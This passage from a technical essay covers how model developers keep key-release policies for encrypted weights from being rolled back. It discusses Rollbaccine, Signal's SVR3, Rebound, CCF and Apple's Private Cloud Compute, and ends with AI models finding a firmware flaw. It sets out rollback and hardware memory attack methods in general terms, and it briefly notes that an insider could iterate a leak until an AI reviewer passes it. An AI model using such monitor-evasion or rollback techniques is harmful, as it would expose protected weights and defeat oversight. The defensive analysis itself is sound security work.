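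The monitor's record must also survive a restart. Wilde and colleagues keep it in a replay-protected memory block, an area of the flash storage found in many vehicles. On a device without one, the protection lasts only until the next reboot, because an attacker can then roll back the record. A developer can't simply add Keyfort to an Intel or AMD server, because the chip maker controls the firmware that does the monitor's job there.

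### Rolling back a key service's policy

Suppose a key service runs in an enclave on a server without such a record. Version 40 of its policy lists releases A and B. Release A has a memory leak, so the developer sends version 41, which lists only B. The service seals the new policy and writes it to the host's disk.

A host that kept a copy of version 40 can now carry out a state rollback. It restarts the key service with the old file and then starts release A, which passes attestation and receives the data key. The developer's records still list A as retired.

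The attack requires a restart. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROLLBACCINE* that a running program can detect an old file by comparing its hash with one kept in memory. A crash erases the hash in memory, so the restarted program can't distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash.

A counter that only goes up would expose the old file, but the service can't update the counter and the file at the same moment. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on databases replicated across enclaves, describes the problems with updating either one first.

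If the service raises the counter first, a crash can leave the counter at 41 and the newest file at 40. This looks just like an attack, so the service has to refuse the file. A power cut at the wrong moment would then stop every enclave from getting a key.

If the service writes the file before advancing the counter, a crash can leave a spare file that becomes valid later. Suppose the developer drafts version 41, adding release C but forgetting to remove A. The service seals the draft, and the machine crashes before the counter moves. The service restarts with version 40, which still matches the counter. The developer sends a corrected version 41 without A, and this time the counter moves to 41. Two sealed files now have the number 41, and the host can restore the one that lists A.

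*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a rule from an earlier system, Ariadne. After every crash, recovery raises the counter by two. In the example, the counter would go from 40 to 42, so the abandoned draft could never match it.

Early versions of SGX had a counter, but Burke and colleagues note that Intel TDX and AMD SEV don't, so a developer needs a TPM, a hardware security module or a separate counter service. TPMs can limit how often software raises a counter. That limit would matter for a busy database, but a key release policy might change only a few times a month.

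### Rollbaccine: a second copy of the disk

A counter can help detect that a file is old, but recovering the newer version requires a copy. Rollbaccine keeps copies on other machines by sending every disk write to a backup that also runs in an enclave, so a service can recover the current policy after an attack. Because Rollbaccine works beneath the file system, the key service's code doesn't have to change.

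Waiting for the backup on every write would be slow, so Rollbaccine waits only on the writes that programs already mark as needing to survive a crash. It sends the others in the background. The hashes that prove which disk blocks are current stay in the enclaves' memory. After a crash, the restarted machine gets the hashes from the most up-to-date backup, checks its own disk against them and replaces any old blocks.

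The key service's programmer must therefore mark the write to the policy file as one that must survive. Otherwise, the host can crash the machine before the new version reaches the backup. Chu and colleagues don't count that as a rollback, and Rollbaccine doesn't prevent it. The service should wait until the marked write has finished before telling the developer that it has retired release A.

Chu and colleagues tested Rollbaccine on Azure machines with AMD's SEV-SNP, using one main machine and one backup. The PostgreSQL database lost 15% of its throughput and took 19% longer to respond. HDFS, a large file system, lost at most 5% of its throughput, but a simulated mail server that forces data to disk every four operations lost 71%. A key service writes its policy so rarely that the slowdown would hardly affect it.

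Recovery is slower. A restarted machine with a 600 GB disk took 11 seconds to fetch the hashes and about 395 seconds to check the disk, in addition to the one to eleven minutes it took to start up. At the same speed, checking a 1 GB disk holding only policies and wrapped keys would take less than a second.

By default, Rollbaccine has no spare machines. If the backup fails, the main machine can still read its own disk, but it can't finish a marked write until the operator replaces the backup. A hostile host could therefore crash the backup just as the developer retires release A, and the key service might continue to apply version 40 while it waits to save version 41. The developer would notice that no confirmation had arrived. A cautious key service would stop releasing keys as soon as it received a stricter policy, and resume only after saving that policy.

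If an attacker takes down all the machines at once and rolls back their disks, the restarted service can't find enough up-to-date copies. It detects this and refuses to continue, so nobody can get a key under either the old policy or the current one. Chu and colleagues argue that a cloud provider has little to gain from this attack, because the customer would notice the outage and could act against the provider.

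The host could also pretend that a machine had crashed, let the operator start a replacement, and split requests between the two. One copy of the key service would then apply version 40 and the other version 41. Rollbaccine prevents this by giving every restarted machine a new identity and recording the current group of machines in CCF, a replicated database that runs in enclaves. The developer must then protect CCF's record too, but Rollbaccine consults it only during recovery, and one CCF service can support many installations.

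### SVR3: no disk at all

The messaging service Signal runs a key recovery system that writes no files, so an attacker has no old ones to restore. The system, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), lets users who lose their phones recover their encryption keys with a PIN. PINs are short, so the servers limit the number of guesses. An attacker who could keep restoring an old guess count would have unlimited guesses, much as restoring an old policy gives a retired release another chance at the weight key.

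*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how SVR3 holds the whole database in enclave memory and copies it between servers, so the host has no sealed file to replace with an older one. A server that restarts has empty memory and must join as a new member. It copies the current data from another server after the two have checked that they run exactly the same code.

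Someone with physical access might still replace pages of a server's memory with older ones. SVR3 therefore requires more servers to agree on each change than an ordinary replicated database would. For *m* servers, of which an attacker may roll back up to *s*, the number that must agree is

⌊(*m* + *s*) / 2⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Signal uses seven servers and sets *s* to 2, so five must agree. Any two groups of five out of seven have at least three servers in common. Even if an attacker rolls back two of these, the third still has the latest entry and rejects a conflicting one. An ordinary database would need only four of the seven, and two groups of four might share a single server.

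The stricter rule makes the cluster less tolerant of ordinary crashes:

| Event in a cluster of seven voting servers | Result |
|---|---|
| Two servers crash | The other five continue and can admit replacements |
| Three servers crash at once | The cluster stops, and restarted servers can't rejoin because that also takes five votes |
| All seven restart | The data is gone |
| An attacker rolls back the memory of two servers | The record stays correct |
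| An attacker rolls back the memory of three servers | The protocol no longer guarantees the record |

Crashes spread over several days do less harm, because the cluster removes missing servers and promotes spare ones in their place.

Signal runs separate clusters on Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's and Nitro in Amazon's, and splits each user's secret among them, so an attacker has to break all three to get it. In tests, storing or recovering a key took 365 milliseconds on average. The test system, with five servers in each cloud and room for 10 million users, cost $2,110 a month, or $0.0025 per user per year. Connell and colleagues reported in 2024 that millions of people were already using an initial version and that Signal was still rolling out the full system.

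A model developer has far fewer clients, so the monthly bill matters more than the price per user. Five servers in one cloud would cost about $700 a month at these prices, which is very little compared with the cost of running a large model. A delay of a third of a second is also negligible for an enclave that then spends minutes loading weights.

Losing the data would be more serious for a weight developer than for Signal. Signal's users usually still have the secret on their phones, so the app can back it up again, and the loss affects only people who lose their phones before that happens. If a weight developer's cluster held the only copy of the wrapping key, losing it would make every wrapped data key useless. The developer would need a protected backup of the wrapping key, or a protected copy of the weights that it could encrypt again. It should keep the policy separately and load the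 newest version by hand, since restoring a backup that contains both could bring back version 40.

A microcode update that requires a restart would wipe a server's memory, so Signal adds servers on patched hardware one at a time and then shuts down the old ones. New server code is harder to introduce because the enclaves share data only with others that have the same measurement. Signal starts a second cluster with the new code, and users' apps move the secrets across. New versions of the app take about 90 days to reach everyone, so both clusters run during that time.

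For a key service, this separation would stop an old, flawed release from obtaining anything the developer gives only to the new release. But the old cluster would still have its own copy of the wrapping key and its own policy. If the developer retired release A only in the new cluster, an attacker could request the key from the old cluster. The developer can load the new cluster without waiting for millions of phones, so it has no reason to run both clusters for 90 days.

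De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026, *DDRop*) used $159 of parts to build a memory device that silently discards writes, so a server reads stale encrypted data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, the attack also let them give their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. A record of software or policy versions doesn't protect against this attack.

### Rebound: going back on purpose

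Most of these designs treat any return to an old version as an attack, but operators often have a legitimate reason for it. A new release may crash under real traffic, or a configuration file may contain a mistake. The quickest repair is usually to reinstall the last version that worked.

Burke and colleagues designed Rebound to let an operator return to an earlier version without letting the host do the same. A trusted program, the reference monitor, runs in isolation from the application and approves every change. When an operator goes back, Rebound records a new version with the old contents. If version 41 of a program fails, for example, Rebound can restore the contents of version 40 as version 42, with a note of where they came from. The counter moves forward to 42 and the old sealed record of version 40 stays invalid, so the host gains nothing by restoring it.

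Rebound keeps three records that can only grow: a catalogue of versions, a list of recovery points and a log of who asked for each change and why. It reduces each record to a single hash and combines them:

*R* = H(*V* ‖ *S* ‖ *L*)

*V*, *S* and *L* are the hashes of the catalogue, the recovery points and the log. The monitor seals *R* together with the current counter value, so the host can't replace one record with an older copy while leaving the others unchanged.

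This also protects the operator's choice. In a simpler system, the host could show the operator an old list of recovery points with a genuine old seal, and lead them to pick a version the developer had already rejected. Rebound would detect the old list by checking it against the latest *R*.

To retire a version, the developer adds a permanent entry to the log, which Burke and colleagues call a tombstone. The monitor then refuses to go back to that version. The developer can delete the files afterwards to save space, and the log still shows what existed and who retired it.

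Burke and colleagues tested Rebound with GitLab, a common system for building and releasing software, on AMD SEV-SNP machines. Rebound added less than a second to the build of llama2.c, a small program that runs language models. With Rebound, the SQLite database took 230 seconds to build and deploy instead of 220, an increase of just under 5%. Going back to an earlier release took about 20 seconds, less than one second of which was due to Rebound.

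### Whether authorised rollback brings back the flaw

Suppose release B fixes the memory leak in release A, but B then crashes under heavy traffic. If the developer hasn't added a tombstone for A, Rebound will let an authorised operator return to A. The monitor checks that A is genuine and that the operator has permission, but neither check detects the leak. If the developer adds the tombstone as soon as B ships, Rebound blocks A but leaves no earlier release to fall back on. The operator of an exact measurement list faces the same choice about when to delete A, and the safer fallback is again a copy of A with only the security fix added.

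Before the tombstone, an attacker with a stolen operator account can order the rollback too. Rebound would keep a record of the order that the attacker couldn't erase. That helps an investigator find out what happened, but a weight key may leak within seconds of A's return. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that insiders can misuse commands they are allowed to give. They mention approval by two people out of three as a possible safeguard, but leave such rules to future work. A weight developer should have such rules in place before it allows any rollback.

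Tombstones need such rules as well. An insider could retire every good release and leave the operator with nothing to return to.

A tombstone may also miss a second copy of the same code. In Burke and colleagues' protocol, it applies to a numbered version or a recovery point, not to the contents. If an operator once went back from version 41 to 40, the catalogue lists the same program as both 40 and 42. Retiring only version 40 would apparently leave 42 available. Rebound's history query matches versions by the hash of their contents, so the developer can use it to find every copy before adding tombstones.

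Rebound also cannot refuse changes that bypass it. An attacker who controls a host and has A's image can start it directly, so the key service has to remove A's measurement from its policy when the developer adds the tombstone. If the two systems are separate, the developer has to make both changes.

Rebound can also protect the policy file, but a developer should rarely need to roll that file back. Suppose version 41 removes A as intended but has a typo in B's measurement, so no enclave can start. Going back to version 40 would restore service but also readmit A. Writing a version 42 that corrects B's measurement and leaves A out takes no longer. The developer can therefore add a tombstone for version 40 as soon as 41 takes effect, without waiting to see whether 41 works.

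## Fast patches and careful review: Microsoft's and Apple's release procedures

Even if a key service always keeps its newest policy, someone must decide which releases that policy allows, and that decision takes time. Suppose release A of a weight-loading enclave has a memory leak and release B fixes it. A stays in service while the developer reviews B. But if the developer reviews B quickly, they may miss a new mistake that leaks the weights, or a few lines that an insider added on purpose.

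*Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, notes that critical services often can't tolerate downtime, while security rules may set a tight deadline for fixing serious flaws on every system. It recommends the same order as the AWS example, with the operator deleting the old measurement once the rollout has succeeded. If the rollout fails, the operator deletes the new measurement instead. The paper makes no exception for security fixes, where deleting the new measurement would leave only the flawed release. The group's companion paper, *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025), warns that verifiers may go on accepting old, vulnerable code.

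### How long a known flaw stays open

The time for which an attacker can use a known flaw is

*E* = *w* + *r* + *d* + *k*

where *w* is the time to write the fix, *r* the review, *d* the deployment, and *k* the delay between the end of deployment and the old release losing its right to the key. Suppose writing takes two days and deployment three. The table compares a 14-day review with a 2-day emergency review, and then with an emergency review after which nobody removes A for a month.

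| | Full review | Emergency review | Emergency review, late removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Review | 14 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Deployment | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Removing A from the policy | 1 day | 1 day | 30 days |
| Total exposure | 20 days | 8 days | 37 days |

The emergency review saves 12 days only if the developer removes A promptly. If removal takes 13 days, the total exposure is back to 20 days, and if nobody removes A, the exposure continues indefinitely.

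These totals apply to an attacker who controls a host and can start A there. An outsider who can only send requests to the service can no longer exploit the flaw once the last machine moves to B, which happens after 19 days with the full review and 7 with the emergency review. A developer who watches only the public service could therefore believe that the emergency path worked, even though A could still obtain the key on a host the attacker controls.

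The faster review also has a cost. Let *p* be the chance per day that somebody uses A's flaw to steal the weights, and *q* the chance that B has a leak that only the longer review would have caught and that somebody then exploits. For small values of *p*, the emergency path is safer when

12*p* > *q*

If *p* is 0.1%, the extra 12 days carry a risk of about 1.2%, so the emergency path is worthwhile only if *q* is lower than that. If an exploit for A is already circulating and *p* is 5%, the risk over 12 days is about 46%, and almost any competent fix is better than waiting. Nobody can measure either number well, but the comparison suggests that the decision should depend on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much code B changes, so a single review period for every release makes little sense.

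### Microsoft's framework: members vote on the code

Rollbaccine keeps track of its machines with a database called CCF, Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) presents it as a way for parties that don't trust one another to govern a service together on an untrusted cloud, with a ledger they can audit. A model developer could build its key service on CCF and make an outside auditor one of the members, so that the developer's staff couldn't change the service's code on their own.

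Members propose changes and vote on them. The rule for counting votes is a script called the constitution, according to Microsoft's *Governance*, so each group can set its own. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* gives the order for replacing the software on a running service:

1. Members approve the measurement of the new code.
2. Operators start new servers with that code, usually as many as there were before, and members vote on each server before it joins.
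3. Members retire the old servers one after another.
4. Operators shut the old servers down, and members remove the old code from the approved list.

A service with three servers grows to six and then shrinks back to three. It can answer read requests throughout, but it stops accepting changes for a few seconds whenever it has to choose a new lead server.

Forgetting the last step is less harmful here than with AWS's list of image digests. Members approve each new server by a hash of that server's public key, according to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, so a server that an attacker starts with the old code must still wait for a vote. This helps only if members check what they are voting on, and voting on each server is more practical for the handful in a key service than for the several hundred that run a model.

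On AMD machines in Azure, CCF also checks the software around its own code. Microsoft's page on *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a hash of the container's policy and a signed statement that the base image, the small virtual machine beneath the container, has an approved measurement. New servers must present a statement from an issuer the members already trust. Checking only the issuer would admit any base image that issuer ever endorsed, so members who rely on this check should also require a minimum image version.

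CCF 6.0 added a minimum version for AMD's firmware, with a separate entry for each processor model. According to Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide*, a new service copies the entry from the first machine that starts it, and a machine that starts a disaster recovery also fills in its own values. This is convenient when all the machines are alike, but if the first one has outdated firmware, the service starts with an outdated minimum. Members should check the minimum after every new start or recovery. It applies to servers when they join, so after raising it, members also have to replace any server that joined with older firmware.

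A service that upgrades from version 5 has no minimum firmware version until members vote for one, and new servers may be unable to join in the meantime. Microsoft's sample proposal for AMD's Milan chips sets all four firmware version numbers to 255, the maximum. Copying it unchanged would lock out every genuine Milan machine, because real firmware has much lower numbers. Shen and Qin's attack could still get past this minimum, because someone with a chip's root secret can claim SVN 255.

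Microsoft describes one upgrade procedure, with no separate route for urgent fixes. CCF carries out a proposal as soon as it passes, which in one of Microsoft's examples happens on the second vote in favour, so the wait depends on how quickly members vote. The procedure has no compulsory pause like the 24 hours that RAND gives as an example for code that handles weights. A group that wants such a pause, or a lower threshold for emergencies, has to write it into the constitution before an emergency occurs. If members wait until a flaw appears, they have to agree on the rule and the fix at the same time.

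A rushed upgrade can also take a CCF service down. The upgrade procedure runs old and new code side by side, and in versions 6.0.0 and 6.0.1, the new servers could fail to read the ledger and crash if a version 5 server took over as leader after a new server had led. Repairing the service might then require disaster recovery. Microsoft now tells users to upgrade directly from the latest version 5 to 6.0.2. A reviewer who tested the new release only by itself would have missed the bug, so even a two-day review should include a test with both versions running.

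After retiring servers, members can also vote to change the key that encrypts the ledger. CCF then encrypts new entries with the new key, but earlier entries stay encrypted with the old one. If the old code may have leaked the ledger key, and the ledger contains a model's wrapping key, the members have to replace the wrapping key too.

### Apple's devices check a public log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It protects users' prompts instead of model weights, but its release rule is much like a key policy. The device encrypts each request and gives the key only to servers whose attestation it accepts, so it acts as the key service.

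According to Apple's 2024 overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, the device requires the server to have a certificate that Apple issued after inspecting the hardware, and a measurement that matches a release in a public log. Apple alone decides what goes into the log, but the log is append-only, so others can detect it if Apple removes an entry.

Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Devices can therefore start using a release before anyone outside Apple has seen its code. Outside review comes afterwards and is meant to catch a bad release rather than block it.

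Researchers can use the software described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check that the log is consistent, download the program files for each release, run the release on a Mac and modify it to see how it behaves. However, Apple publishes only part of the source code, so they can't rebuild a release and compare measurements. They need to examine the program files closely because some of Apple's promises depend entirely on them. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) gives the deletion of requests as an example. A server has to see the user's prompt to answer it, and no cryptographic protocol can force the server to delete it afterwards. Attestation can't show whether Apple keeps such promises either, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out, but the log makes it harder for Apple to replace a release secretly.

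Apple doesn't describe an emergency procedure in the overview, and it needs one less than a CCF group does. An urgent fix has to pass only Apple's internal review before Apple logs it and installs it on the servers. Apple doesn't say how long that review takes. But a harmful release could also run for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it. If the release leaks prompts, the damage stops growing when Apple withdraws it. A release that leaks model weights has to run only once to expose them, so a weight developer who installed releases before outsiders could inspect them, as Apple does, would be taking a larger risk.

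The log complicates retiring a release, because the device accepts a server whose release is in the log and old releases stay there permanently. If the device checked nothing else, a flawed release from 2024 would still pass. However, Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, so Apple can stop approving the old release. The overview does not specify whether an approval expires, or whether someone who controlled a server could reuse an earlier one.

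Since June 2026 Apple has also been extending PCC to Google's data centres, on machines with Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps sole control over which software its devices trust, and it counts everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base. It will also publish all the program files for this deployment. This should bring firmware updates under the same public scrutiny as Apple's own code, but it also gives Apple more software to approve and retire. For example, Apple will have to decide whether to accept Intel's year-long grace period for old firmware. Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year.

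A weight developer can adopt Apple's log design and add a short list of current releases. The log would permanently record every release the developer has approved, and only releases on the list could receive the key. To retire a release, the developer would delete it from the list and record the deletion in the log. Auditors could then measure *k* for every past release by comparing dates.

### Keeping the loader small

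Removing unneeded software from a loader's image reduces the number of releases that need review. Most updates to the image come from the software around the loader, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image, adding only the libraries the loader needs and auditing each of them. Suppose an image needs 12 security releases a year, nine of them for packages that the loader never uses. If each review takes 14 days, removing those packages cuts the total review time from 168 days to 42, because only three releases remain.

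Apple goes further in Google's data centres by keeping the servers' keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. A malformed request might break the program that reads it, but that program doesn't hold the keys. This separation is less useful for model weights, because the program that runs the model needs the weights, and a thief who breaks into it can copy them without the key.

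The split would work better if the GPU or other accelerator did the decryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can use the key, and the software on the main processor passes along encrypted data it can't read. The developer could then patch the main processor's software quickly without putting the weights at risk. In their other design, the main processor decrypts the weights first, so that processor's software needs the full review.

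If a CCF application is written in JavaScript, developers can update the application alone without new servers or a new measurement, but the members still have to approve the new version by vote. Using a small, stable program to load other code makes the rollout faster, but somebody still has to review the loaded code, and the program's measurement no longer identifies it.

### Reviewing only what changed

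If reviewers have already approved A and B differs from it by 40 lines, they can read those 40 lines in two days. This is the best reason to ship a security fix without new features. Reading only the changed lines is enough only if the compiled programs differ in the same places as the source code. Reproducible builds let reviewers confirm this. Without them, reviewers can compare the programs with a tool such as BinDiff, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for checking a program against its source.

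A short diff can still be complex, because changing the one line that sets a library's version can bring in thousands of lines of other people's code. An insider can also split a leak across two releases that each look harmless. For example, one release might add a diagnostic buffer and the next might send its contents out of the enclave.

Reviewers should therefore compare each release with the last one that passed a full review, which may not be the last one that shipped. Suppose release A passed a full review, B shipped after a two-day review, and C follows a month later. If the reviewers compare C only with B, nobody examines B's changes properly. Comparing C with A covers both sets of changes.

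### A second review after an emergency

The developer can also approve B quickly and finish the review while B is running. The two-day check would cover the fix and any new way for data to leave the enclave. The key policy would end B's access to the key 14 days after that approval unless B had passed the full review. As with an expiry date on A's permission, forgetting the full review would cause an outage instead of leaving an unreviewed release in service.

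*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a suitable mechanism. Devices that send data to the system can require several signed endorsements of a program, including one from an auditor who didn't write it. Each endorsement must come with proof that it appears in a public log run by an independent non-profit. A key service could accept the developer's endorsement alone for the first 14 days and require the auditor's as well after that.

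The second review works well against accidents. If B has an obscure bug that nobody has noticed, finding it on day ten probably saves the weights. The review does much less against an insider who wrote B to leak the key, because B can leak it within seconds of its first start. An insider might also create the emergency by reporting a flaw that they had planted or kept to themselves, then offering a fix. The quick review should therefore keep every check that guards against insiders, such as approval by several people and RAND's minimum delay. Reviewers can save time by postponing performance tests and the search for subtle bugs.

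### Withholding the key until the fix is ready

The developer could also remove A from the policy on the day it learns of the flaw and let the model go offline until B is ready. With the earlier numbers, the outage would last up to 19 days with a full review or 7 with an emergency one. Reviewers could take their time without extending the exposure, but customers would lose access to the model during the outage. This may be acceptable for an internal research model or one whose theft would be especially dangerous, but few companies could do it with their main product.

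A milder version removes A from the policy but leaves running enclaves alone. They keep serving, and only those that crash stay down. If a developer has 300 machines and 1% of the enclaves crash each day, about 280 are still running after 7 days and 248 after 19:

300 × 0.99⁷ ≈ 280

300 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 248

Many services could manage with 7% less capacity for a week, but only if demand didn't rise, because the developer couldn't start more machines during that time. The same restriction stops an attacker from starting A on another machine, but enclaves already running A stay vulnerable until the developer shuts them down.

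A developer whose software runs at several kinds of site can withhold the key from only some of them. During the review, for example, it might refuse the key to machines on customers' premises, where the operator may be the attacker, and serve those customers from its own data centre.

### What AI changes

On 22 October 2026 the open-source project TianoCore disclosed a critical flaw in EDK II, the code from which most hardware makers build the firmware that starts a computer. An attacker on the network could take over a machine while it loaded its operating system from another computer, and Google's researchers used the flaw to get past Secure Boot in a laboratory. The faulty calculation dated from April 2008. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that a Google team using Gemini models found the flaw in May, and that an unreleased Anthropic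 model found it independently in early September by reading the code.

This flaw alone wouldn't open an AMD enclave, because SEV-SNP already treats the host's BIOS as hostile. But the dates matter for a developer deciding how long to spend on a review. After 18 years, two companies found the same flaw about four months apart, the second before the first had made it public. A developer who discovers a leak in release A should assume that others with similar models may find it too, perhaps before the fix is ready. That raises *p*, which increases the expected harm from each day of delay.

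This is only one case, and both finders were companies with some of the strongest models available. The code had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. A small loader that several parties have audited should have fewer old flaws left to find. Its developer can also run the same kind of search before each release, when attackers don't yet have a copy.

AI can shorten the developer's side of the work as well. Anthropic's model also wrote the fix, tests for it, versions for older releases and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked the results before sending the fix to the maintainers. Google's system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, all before an engineer looks at them. Suppose similar tools cut the writing of a fix from two days to half a day and the full review from 14 days to four.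 The total exposure becomes

0.5 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.5 days

That is almost as short as the emergency path without AI, which takes 8 days, so the developer would have much less reason to skip the full review.

The EDK II case is evidence only about finding buffer overflows, which is a different task from spotting a deliberately hidden leak. An insider with access to the reviewing model can try versions of a leak until one passes. People should still read the parts of the enclave that handle the key or send data out. The model that reviews a fix should be different from the one that wrote it, and neither should be the model whose weights the enclave protects.

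Deployment has not sped up in the same way. On 1 December, 40 days after TianoCore's disclosure, manufacturers were still releasing the repaired firmware for their servers, model by model. If deployment takes 40 days and the other terms stay at half a day, four days and one day, the exposure is 45.5 days. Cutting the review from four days to two would reduce that by only about 4%. For a firmware flaw that does threaten enclaves, a developer would gain far more by moving the model to machines that already have the fix and refusing the key to the rest.
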